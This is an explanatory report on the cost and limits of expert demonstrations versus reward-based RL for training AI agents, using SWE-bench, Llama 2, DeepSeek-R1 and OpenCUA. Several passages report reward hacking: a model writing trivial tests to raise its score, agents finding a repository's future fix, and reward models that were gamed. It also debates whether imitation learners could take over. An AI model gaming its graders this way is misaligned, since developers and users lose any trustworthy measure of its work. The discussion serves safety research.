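# The cost of expert demonstrations compared with reward design for training AI agents

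## Recorded demonstrations, graded environments and per-step imitation

An AI agent is a language model connected to software in which it can act. It runs a command, edits a file or clicks on a web page, reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers can train it by recording skilled people and teaching the model to copy them. They can also let the model attempt tasks, score the results and make the successful attempts more likely. This second method requires tasks, software to attempt them in and a reliable way to score the outcome. Both methods cost money, and the price affects which one a developer can use on a large scale.

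### One bug, recorded and graded

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training data for coding agents, works in detail through a bug that a user reported in Moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code without using the real ones. A request for the rules of one security group (a named set of firewall rules) returned the rules of every group, because one line of code looked for a setting under the exact name "Filter", found nothing and so applied no filter. The fix changes that line to call a helper function that the neighbouring code already uses.

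An expert demonstration of this task is a trajectory, meaning the full record of one attempt as a sequence of actions and observations, that comes from a skilled person. For the moto bug it might run as follows, with the action first in each item and the observation after it:

1. Run the user's example. Two rules come back instead of one.
2. Open the file that handles the request. Line 197 looks for the exact name "Filter".
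3. Look at the neighbouring function in the same file. It reads its filters with the helper.
4. Open the helper's definition. It collects the numbered filter entries that real requests contain.
5. Search the rest of the code. Other request handlers use the helper too.
6. Replace the call on line 197. The file now contains the fix.
7. Run the tests. They pass.

Recording software can capture much finer detail. *crowd-code*, p(doom)'s extension for the code editor VS Code, logs every insertion, deletion, undo, cursor movement and file switch, along with terminal commands and their output. Its *crowd-code-dataset-1.0* holds such logs from 25 people over six months. The logs don't record a programmer's reasoning, such as why they thought to look at a neighbouring function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, raised this as a possible weakness of imitation,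 since a person's actions may not clearly show their intuition and planning. An AI developer who also wants the reasoning has to pay someone to write it down.

Public code does not supply the missing demonstrations. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that the training portion of SWE-bench, a well-known collection of bug-fixing tasks, contains the finished fixes but not the steps that led to them.

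The same bug can also be used for training by trial. The environment is the software in which the agent acts. Here it is a copy of moto from before the fix, with everything needed to run it and tools for viewing files, editing them and running commands. The task consists of an instruction, here the user's report, and a grader that scores the attempt. A grader may be a person, a model or a program. A program with a fixed check is called a verifier. Where no program can judge the attempt, a person or a model scores it against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

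According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the verifier for a bug fix usually consists of two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails until the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and catches damage elsewhere in the code. The Moto bug shows why a verifier needs both. Moto's existing test searched the returned rules for a match but never counted them, so it passed despite the bug, and a verifier made of that test alone would have accepted an agent that changed nothing. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, an AI model attempting the same fix mistakenly spent about 100 steps rewriting another part of the library and broke a test that had passed before.

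### The two objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model on example outputs. On trajectories it takes the form of per-step imitation: at each step the model sees everything that came before and learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and training makes highly scored ones more likely. The two objectives are:

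$$\text{Per-step imitation:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The history *h<sub>t</sub>* consists of the instruction and all actions and observations before step *t*, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *h<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability the model gives to action *a<sub>t</sub>* after that history. A trajectory τ has *T* steps. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average. In the imitation objective, the average runs over *D*, the set of recorded demonstrations, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the expert's action. In the RL objective, it runs over tasks *x* from a set *X* and over the model's own trajectories on those tasks. *R*(τ) is the grader's score for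 the whole trajectory. For the moto bug, it is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise.

A language model writes each action as a string of tokens (word fragments), so *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes the imitation objective as a sum over tokens. The RL objective has the form used in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) for agents that call tools and receive one score for their final answer.

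Suppose the model gives a probability of 1% to the expert's third step, looking at the neighbouring function. That step adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the imitation sum. If training raises the probability to 50%, the step adds only about 0.7. The sum does not depend on whether the tests passed at the end.

RL has no expert steps to compare the model's steps with, so it compares the model's attempts with one another. If four of 64 rollouts pass, training tries to raise that pass rate of about 6%. If all of them pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a useful task needs a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

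*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two training updates, which are more alike than their objectives suggest. Both raise the log probability of actions. SFT weights recorded actions equally, while RL weights the model's own actions by their score. If a rollout scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the simplest RL update therefore reinforces only the rollouts that passed. A developer can get nearly the same effect by sampling attempts from the model, discarding the failures and running SFT on the rest, which Pan and colleagues call rejection sampling fine-tuning.

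### Why per-step imitation is myopic

A training objective is myopic if it judges each action by itself and gives no credit for later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put the contrast in terms of rewards. At step *i*, ordinary RL favours the action that maximises

$$r_i+\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j,$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the reward at step *j* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to 0 and leaves only *r<sub>i</sub>*. Per-step imitation fits the definition, because the term for step 3 depends on a match with the expert's third action and on nothing that happens afterwards. Under RL, tests that pass at step 7 make the look at the neighbouring function at step 3 more likely.

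A training objective that ignores later steps can still produce far-sighted behaviour. The expert opened the helper's definition because a later edit would depend on it, and a model that copies the expert learns to do the same. The foresight comes from the expert, since the training process does not search for plans of its own.

Some safety researchers value this restriction because a search for high scores can produce plans that nobody wanted. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to satisfy them. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer. It received a high measured reward but scored poorly on good held-out tests. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. It took two steps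 here, because the easy tests led to reward only after the model wrote the code. A myopic form of RL, in which an overseer's opinion of each action replaced rewards from later steps, received less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. The experiment therefore supports myopic objectives in general but provides little evidence about demonstrations themselves. The method also has a drawback, since the agent will not discover good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate.

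They also found that multi-step reward hacking could return despite the myopic objective when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes. This matters for imitation because rejection sampling fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Its loss is myopic, but a grader has already selected the trajectories by outcome, so the model also copies any plans that the grader wrongly scored as successful.

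### The safety case for imitating people

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a broader argument that does not depend on myopia. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate people very poorly. Advanced imitation learners will probably imitate people well, so they will probably not do this. In Cohen and Hutter's view, the same argument does not apply to RL agents that plan over the long term, because developers train them to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

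David Krueger raised the main objection before their paper appeared, in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. He argued that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict those decisions should learn something like the planning process behind them, but probably not exactly. For example, a person might plan over a limited period or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn the planning without the limits. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered and thought the errors might be harmless.

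Cohen and Hutter reply that unlimited planning looks nothing like the data. Even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from a plan that begins by taking over the world as a precaution. A model that predicted human planning in most situations and perfect planning in a few would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset, and training should favour a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument that anything able to simulate a person's reasoning about means and ends must have that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter answer by distinguishing between making a plan and carrying it out. A routine inside the model may work out what a person would do next, but it does not follow that the model would carry out the routine's own plans.

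The reply is convincing against the extreme version of the worry but weaker against a planner that is slightly wrong, because training corrects only errors that show up in the data. A collection of bug fixes contains few situations where a bounded and an unbounded planner would act differently.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also suggests that imitation may not keep a system at human level. Such a model learns from the writing of many people, can use fast search and other tools, and can run as millions of copies that exchange information far faster than people do. That no single human has done something is therefore weaker evidence that the model cannot do it.

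Cohen and Hutter's argument also applies only to imitating humans. SFT works just as well on model-generated trajectories, which developers usually keep only if a grader accepts them. If the model that produced them was trained with RL, the model trained on them copies whatever RL taught the first one. A developer who replaces expert recordings with cheaper model-generated ones still uses the per-step objective but loses much of the safety argument.

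### What the two kinds of material cost

The spending falls under the same headings for demonstrations and for graded tasks, although the money buys different things.

| Cost item | Expert demonstrations | Graded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Doing every recorded task from start to finish | Writing instructions, graders and reference solutions |
| Checking | Confirming that the result is right and the steps are worth copying | Confirming that the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones |
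| Building software | Recording tools and a place to work | A repository, website or application that an agent can run again and again |
| Compute | Training on the recordings | Many rollouts per task, grading and training |
| Repair | Cutting or re-recording bad stretches | Correcting unfair tests and closing loopholes |
| Reuse | Later models can train on the same recordings | A task yields new rollouts until the model nearly always passes |

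The work of checking tasks is easy to underestimate. To screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers and had three of them review each task, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks under a deliberately strict rule, in which one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still found defects among the remaining tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. That share does not apply to the whole collection, because the audit covered tasks that looked suspicious. One flawed test required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

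Loopholes also need to be fixed. Barber and Denain heard of models that looked up later versions of a repository, which contained the fix. An agent in a carelessly prepared copy of moto could find the corrected line 197 in the same way.

Demonstrations need a different check, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy the steps as well as the result. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that 7.6% of one model's trajectories that had passed their tests used all 100 allowed steps without finishing normally.

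Demonstrations have a modest fixed cost, paid once at the start and mostly for recording tools, but a high marginal cost, because each additional trajectory takes more of an expert's time. With graded tasks, most of the human work comes first. Pan and colleagues needed about 200 hours of human work to set up and validate 2,438 coding tasks, roughly five minutes per task. That figure is so low partly because the repositories' own programmers had already written the tests. After setup, each further attempt takes only computing. For *From Patches to Trajectories*, one round of rollouts on about 1,800 of these tasks used about 68 GPU-hours (hours on one of the specialised processors that run AI models), or a little over two minutes per task. The advantage shrinks when tasks quickly stop being useful, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches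 about 70%.

These cost structures are one explanation for why developers turned from copying experts towards RL. The other is that imitation has a capability ceiling, a level of performance it cannot exceed however much data it has. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gave both reasons in 2018, noting that imitation needs experts, whereas feedback can often come from non-experts, and that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise gave no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the people it copies, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that it could.

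Developers may have moved from per-step imitation to RL because of the cost of data or because of a limit on what imitation can achieve. If cost was decisive, they should have kept per-step imitation wherever trajectories became cheap, including trajectories that models generate. If the limit was decisive, they should have moved to RL even where good demonstrations were plentiful.

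## Developers' stated reasons for using fewer human demonstrations (Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1)

Meta and DeepSeek have each published their reasons for relying less on human demonstrations in training, citing both cost and capability. Their papers concern models that answer questions in text, so a demonstration here is a written answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind it, rather than a record of commands and clicks. Developers of agents also have to choose how much to rely on demonstrations.

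### Llama 2: from writing answers to comparing them

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a Meta chat model that is now several generations out of date, and it predates the widespread use of verifiers in training language models. It remains useful because it records that the team changed its mind about RL. At the start of the project, many members preferred to train on written answers, which give a denser training signal, and distrusted RL as unstable.

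For Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote both a prompt and the desired answer, such as a poem for memorising the first ten chemical elements. Millions of examples were already available in outside datasets, but Meta found that many lacked variety and quality. It got notably better results from a smaller number of carefully written examples, and stopped after collecting 27,540. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model trained on these examples, the model's were often as good. Meta concluded that annotators could contribute more by comparing answers than by writing them.

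It went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every written demonstration. In each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, chose the better answer and marked how large the difference was. The comparisons trained a reward model, a second language model that scores answers. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>*, training minimises

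$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where *r* is the score and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the preferred answer wins. If the scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer is two points ahead, the loss falls to about 0.13. Meta then ran RL with the reward model as grader, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

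*Llama 2* reports that RL "proved highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". Meta did not publish what it paid. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the comparisons cost about $8 million, after correcting an earlier guess of $20 million. That would be between five and six dollars per comparison. Written demonstrations would have had to cost about $290 each for Meta to have spent as much on them. If the estimate is roughly right, Meta probably spent more on comparisons than on demonstrations, so RL's cost effectiveness must mean more improvement per dollar rather than lower total spending.

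### Why judging is cheaper than writing

Both jobs begin with the annotator writing a prompt, so the time saved comes from not having to write the answer. The average response in Meta's comparisons had 234 tokens, or about 175 words. If an annotator writes 20 words a minute and reads 240, writing one such answer takes nearly nine minutes, while reading two takes about a minute and a half. A model can generate both answers with little computing. The gap is narrower when errors are hard to spot, because checking a plausible wrong answer takes longer than reading it.

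A written answer is also only one training example, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons can score any number of new answers without a person. But as the chat model improves, it writes answers unlike those the reward model has seen, and the scores become less accurate. Meta therefore gathered comparisons in weekly batches, which made judging a recurring cost.

*Llama 2* adds that the quality of human-written answers varies widely, and that a model trained on them learns the bad ones too. Annotators arguably disagree less when they compare answers than when they write them. Meta's figures support this mainly for clear cases. Its reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' preferences on 80.7% of the pairs where they saw a significant difference, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where they saw almost none, close to the 50% expected by chance.

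Training on comparisons can also produce a model that writes better answers than its annotators. Suppose an annotator's best answers would rate 7 out of 10. Per-step imitation trains the model to match those answers and does not reward it for writing a 9. With comparisons, the model writes two answers, which might happen to rate 6 and 8. The annotator could not have written the 8 but can see that it is better. The reward model learns to score such answers higher, RL makes them more common, and the next pair may be an 8 and a 9. *Llama 2* compares this to the way people can criticise art without being artists.

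The process depends on the model sometimes producing something better than the annotator could, and on the annotator recognising it, so it is limited by what people can judge rather than what they can write. When annotators cannot tell a better answer from one that only sounds better, further comparisons teach the model to sound better. *Llama 2* offers this as a conjecture about why language models outdo annotators at some writing tasks, so it is better evidence of Meta's thinking than of the effect itself.

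### R1-Zero: no human reasoning and no human judge

DeepSeek also removed the human judge. *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September, describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, while R1, the finished product, combines RL with SFT.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade R1-Zero's answers. For mathematics questions, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming questions, it ran tests. The model received a separate reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek rejected trained reward models of the kind Meta had used for R1-Zero because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL and needed retraining. In a later DeepSeek run that used a reward model for helpfulness,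 the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

DeepSeek reduced the human contribution to questions with checkable answers. Its RL data included 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, but no proofs, because their correctness is hard to determine. Some contest sites do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. It then used known correct solutions to identify faulty tests, and known wrong solutions to find which of the remaining tests could catch errors.

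DeepSeek's RL algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same question with this formula:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of attempt *i*, *G* is the size of the group, and *A<sub>i</sub>*, the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If four of 16 attempts are right and each right answer gets a reward of 1, a right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) addresses this weakness by using a small set of expert demonstrations as preferred examples against the model's own attempts. So demonstrations are still worth buying for problems that a model never solves by itself.

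The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, and to 77.9% according to the revised version. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the RL training included no worked examples of such checking.

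DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text for R1-Zero's base model already contained a significant volume of reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Pretraining itself trains a model to imitate text, most of it written by people. When DeepSeek tried RL on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it produced no meaningful gains on AIME. Lambert, in *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, lists as an open question whether RL discovers new abilities or draws out what pretraining has already taught. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can skip human demonstrations after pretraining, given a strong enough base model.

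### DeepSeek's reasons

The DeepSeek-R1 paper calls the supervised data in earlier work "time-intensive to gather" and describes the labour of curating good human reasoning traces as an obstacle to scaling. It also warns that starting from human demonstrations "risks constraining models to emulate human reasoning patterns", which could keep them from finding new strategies. It adds that written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn.

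DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning but abandoned the approach because the team found it hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct. Labelling by hand did not scale, and using a trained grader reintroduced reward hacking. These problems matter for the safety case in the previous section because the myopic form of RL that Farquhar and colleagues tested depends on an overseer's judgement of single steps.

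Press accounts of DeepSeek-R1 emphasised money. Nature Asia reported that using RL in place of human examples cut training cost and complexity. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* likewise explained that the usual method costs more because of the amount of human-annotated data it requires.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek ran R1-Zero on 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours, which cost $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour. Creating the SFT data cost another $10,000 and training R1 cost $82,000, for a total of $294,000. This total covers only computing, so it excludes staff, annotators and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. RL was cheap here because it built on this much more expensive model.

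The $10,000 paid for a dataset of about 800,000 examples, or just over one cent per example. Even if the whole $294,000 were counted, each example would have cost only about 37 cents. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning traces that an RL-trained model produced and a grader accepted. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and were partly reused from an earlier model. The math examples averaged 6,094 tokens, or perhaps 4,500 words. A person typing at 40 words a minute would need almost two hours to type one, not counting the time to solve the problem.

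RL still requires skilled people. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) report that AI laboratories recruit people with doctorates in science to write hard questions and rubrics. They also judge that RL uses data efficiently but computing power inefficiently.

DeepSeek still used some human writing. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so annotators rewrote some of it in a natural, conversational style. A model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. For tasks without a reliable grader, such as creative writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create SFT data and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. It made little use of RL in software engineering because the tests took so long to run, although it later applied the method to coding and other agent environments with DeepSeek-V3.2.

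### Small models that imitated R1

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from the same paper. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science questions. The other received only SFT on the 800,000 examples. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation.

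| Test | Direct RL | SFT on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Per-step imitation performed best on every test, so a weakness in the training objective cannot explain why developers turned to RL, at least for reasoning problems of this kind. The deciding factor was whose work the model copied. In support of this, *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that models trained on a strong teacher's outputs consistently beat those trained directly on human-written data.

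The result is still weak support for imitating people, because the imitator's advantage came from a much larger model that had acquired its skill through RL. The comparison also left out the compute used to train that teacher. The imitator scored below the teacher's 79.8% on AIME, which is consistent with the teacher's ability limiting the imitator's, but the imitator's smaller size could also explain the gap. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

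The intermediate versions of R1 suggest that a model trained on another model's traces can outperform the model that wrote them. SFT on a few thousand of the edited traces brought DeepSeek-V3-Base to 59.0% on AIME 2024, and a round of RL raised that to 74.0%. DeepSeek then retrained the base model by SFT on this model's correct traces, together with other material, and the retrained model scored 78.1%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the improvement over the model that wrote the traces amounts to about one question, but it is plausible because a model that copies only another model's successes can become more reliable than the original.

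Other developers have continued to use imitation where reasoning traces are cheap. Lambert describes OpenThinker3-7B, a small model from June 2025 that reached strong reasoning performance through SFT alone. It was trained on a public collection of 1.2 million examples whose reasoning came from another model. For MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, Xiaomi trained a specialist teacher in each domain and then trained one student on feedback from all of them. The student received feedback on every token it generated, which Lambert considers more sample-efficient than a single score for the whole answer.

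### Reasons given in 2026

The robotics paper *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) calls human demonstrations a strong baseline but "expensive to collect and difficult to scale". Its experiments fine-tuned robot controllers on 20, 30, 50 or 100 trajectories, which came either from people operating the robot remotely or from the robot's own attempts, filtered by a verifier. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, both sources produced the same success rate at 100 trajectories. On a task of inserting a marker, their success rates were within five percentage points of each other at every dataset size. If human and filtered robot trajectories teach about equally well, cost alone is enough reason to prefer the robot's.

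Graded tasks, like demonstrations, are expensive to write by hand because of the labour involved, and developers have responded to both problems by automating. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an open-weight model that operates graphical interfaces, attributes the expense of writing tasks to the need for the instruction, starting state and grader to agree. The model's developers therefore generate tasks automatically and require every verifier to return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a reference solution. A verifier can pass that check and still implement the instruction incorrectly, so a second stage tests and repairs the verifiers independently.

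### Sorting the reasons into cost and ceiling

Developers' stated reasons are weaker evidence of their motives than what they do when trajectories become cheap, but the reasons given in the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 papers can at least be categorized.

| Stated reason | Paper | Cost or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| RL was effective for the money and time it took | *Llama 2* | Cost |
| The best annotators' writing caps the model | *Llama 2* | Ceiling |
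| The model already wrote about as well as the annotators, so they should compare answers instead | *Llama 2* | Both |
| Supervised data takes a long time to gather | *DeepSeek-R1* | Cost |
| Labelling single steps by hand does not scale | *DeepSeek-R1* | Cost |
| Human examples may hold a model to human ways of reasoning | *DeepSeek-R1* | Ceiling |
| Human solutions leave out reflection and checking | *DeepSeek-R1* | Both |

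Meta's decision to stop at 27,540 demonstrations shows how the two kinds of reason run together. Suppose each further demonstration costs *c* dollars and closes a small fraction *k* of the gap between the model's quality *q* and the demonstrators' quality *q*\*. One unit of improvement then costs about

$$\frac{c}{k\,(q^{*}-q)}.$$

The price of further improvement from demonstrations rises without limit as the model approaches the skill of the people it copies, even if their wages never change. Near that point, demonstrations are poor value because imitation has almost reached its ceiling. Cheaper annotators would lower *c* without raising *q*\*, so they would only delay the problem.

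DeepSeek's complaint that human demonstrations lack reflection is also ambiguous. The omission may be a matter of cost, since a developer could pay experts to write down every check and false start. But experts may not know their own thinking well enough to record it, however much they are paid. Testing which explanation is right would require training R1-Zero's base model on a large set of full human reasoning traces and comparing the result with R1-Zero. At two hours or more per trace, 100,000 traces would take at least 200,000 hours of expert work, so cost also makes it hard to test the limits of human demonstrations.

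## Recording people as they use computers (OpenCUA and Meta)

Human demonstrations cost much less when software can record them as a person works. A person can demonstrate how to format a slide just by formatting one, without having to type out every word as they would when explaining the reasoning for a mathematics problem. Developers want such recordings to train computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

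*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and several other universities. The project paid people to record tasks, then published many of the recordings, the models trained on them and the costs. In April 2026, Meta instead began recording its own employees during their normal work, but it paused the programme two months later.

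### How thousands of events become about 19 steps

OpenCUA's recorder, AgentNet Tool, runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It captures video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree (a structured list of the on-screen buttons, menus and text fields). A browser plugin also saves the structure of web pages.

A single task can produce thousands of low-level events, because even one movement of the mouse passes through many positions. A set of rules compresses them:

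- Of each mouse movement before a click or drag, only the start and end remain.
- Successive scrolls in one direction become one scroll with a total distance.
- Successive key presses become one string of text, and a combination such as Ctrl+C becomes a single action.
- Gestures with several parts, such as a double-click, also become one action.

Typing "scores", for example, produces 12 events (a press and a release for each letter), which the rules combine into one action that writes the word. After this compression, the average task has 18.6 steps.

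The software also pairs each action with a screenshot of what the person saw before taking it. For a click, it goes back to the start of the mouse movement and searches backwards from there for the last visibly different frame. In a frame from the moment of the click, the pointer would already be on the button, and a model could learn simply to click wherever the pointer is. The result is a trajectory of screenshots and actions, which per-step imitation requires.

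Annotators chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, or invented new ones with the help of YouTube tutorials. XLANG Lab's examples include calculating the average and standard deviation of scores in Google Sheets and buying a particular Kindle book on Amazon. Annotators wrote down the goal of each task and could edit the recording before submitting it. Earlier projects had asked for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues allowed errors because they wanted the training data to include mistakes and how people recover from them. This probably also saved money, since annotators didn't have to start again after a wrong click.

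### The price of 22,625 recordings

The released dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks, which part-time annotators recorded over six months at about ten an hour. Annotation cost about $20,000, or $0.88 per task. The project also paid about $0.60 per task for an AI model to write reasoning for the steps. Wang and colleagues put the total at about $32,000, or $1.41 per task. The two parts add up to slightly more because the published figures are rounded.

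At ten tasks an hour, the recordings took about 2,260 hours, or 13 months of full-time work for one person. The project therefore paid about $8.84 an hour, including whatever the annotation companies kept. In all, 634 people contributed. Students supplied about 42% of the uploads, and the rest came from four annotation companies and Prolific, a website where people do small paid tasks.

The true cost was somewhat higher, because the $32,000 covers only annotation and model-written reasoning. It excludes building the recorder and paying the staff who checked every task by hand. Moonshot AI annotated the recordings made on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, and allowed the project to release 5,000 of them. If Moonshot paid for those separately, the other 17,625 tasks cost about $1.13 each to annotate.

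Even so, the recordings were cheap compared with the computing. Training OpenCUA-7B, one of the smaller models, took eight days on 128 A100 processors, or nearly 25,000 processor-hours. That would cost about $49,000 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800 processors. Much of the computing was used to train on general text and images rather than recordings of computer use.

A million recordings at OpenCUA's price would cost about $1.4 million, less than a fifth of Lambert's estimate of what Meta spent on comparisons for Llama 2. So price is unlikely to stop a large developer from using human demonstrations for everyday computer tasks. Harder work would cost more, because most experts charge far more than $8.84 an hour, and GPT-4o classified only 12.9% of the AgentNet tasks as requiring professional knowledge.

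### What a click leaves out

Like logs of a programmer's edits, a recording of clicks leaves out the person's reasons. A click may depend on something the person read on an earlier screen, a plan for the next ten steps, or a mistake they noticed in the previous step. An agent that learns only from clicks and screenshots has to infer these reasons.

Suppose the task is to insert a table with two columns into a slide, and the person accidentally inserts one with three. The next recorded action is Ctrl+Z. A model that sees only the screenshots might give that action a probability of 2%, which adds about 3.9 to the imitation loss. If the model first reads a note that the table has one column too many, the probability might rise to 90% and the loss fall to about 0.1. Written reasoning therefore splits the prediction at each step into two parts:

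$$-\log \pi_\theta(z_t\mid h_t)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the written thought, and *h<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the history and the action, as before. The model learns to write the thought first and then act on it. A pretrained language model can already notice that three is more than two, so the thought connects the unfamiliar task of clicking to knowledge the model has.

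OpenCUA's annotators did not write these thoughts. The project instead used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, in three roles:

1. A reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action and looks for errors and unnecessary steps. Training does not teach the model to imitate the steps it flags.
2. A generator receives the goal, the history and the recorded action, with a red marker and an enlarged image showing where the person clicked. It describes the screen, writes a thought that may include planning or correcting an earlier error, and states the action in a few words.
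3. A summariser rewrites vague goals more precisely and scores the whole trajectory.

Having people write the thoughts themselves would have cost much more. At 30 words for each of 18.6 steps, they would write about 560 words per task. That would take 28 minutes at 20 words a minute, compared with six minutes to record the task. At $8.84 an hour, the writing would cost about $4.10 per task, nearly seven times what the model cost.

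In the cheaper method, the generator is given the person's action and writes a plausible reason for it, which may differ from the person's real one. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's safety argument for imitation, because a model trained this way copies its actions from people but its reasoning from an AI model.

### Results with and without the reasoning

The main test was OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks in which a program sets up each starting state and checks the result. Its developers later fixed outdated software, faulty checks and ambiguous instructions, and released the corrected version as OSWorld-Verified. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues also used models of different sizes, so the table pairs results that share a benchmark and a base model.

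| Base model | Training on recordings | Benchmark | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | About 27,000 bare recordings | OSWorld | 4.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | About 27,000 recordings with reasoning and the full recipe | OSWorld | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | OSWorld-Verified | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | About 40,000 recordings with reasoning | OSWorld-Verified | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% |
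| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | A larger number of recordings with reasoning, and 8,000 model-generated trajectories | OSWorld-Verified | 45.0% |

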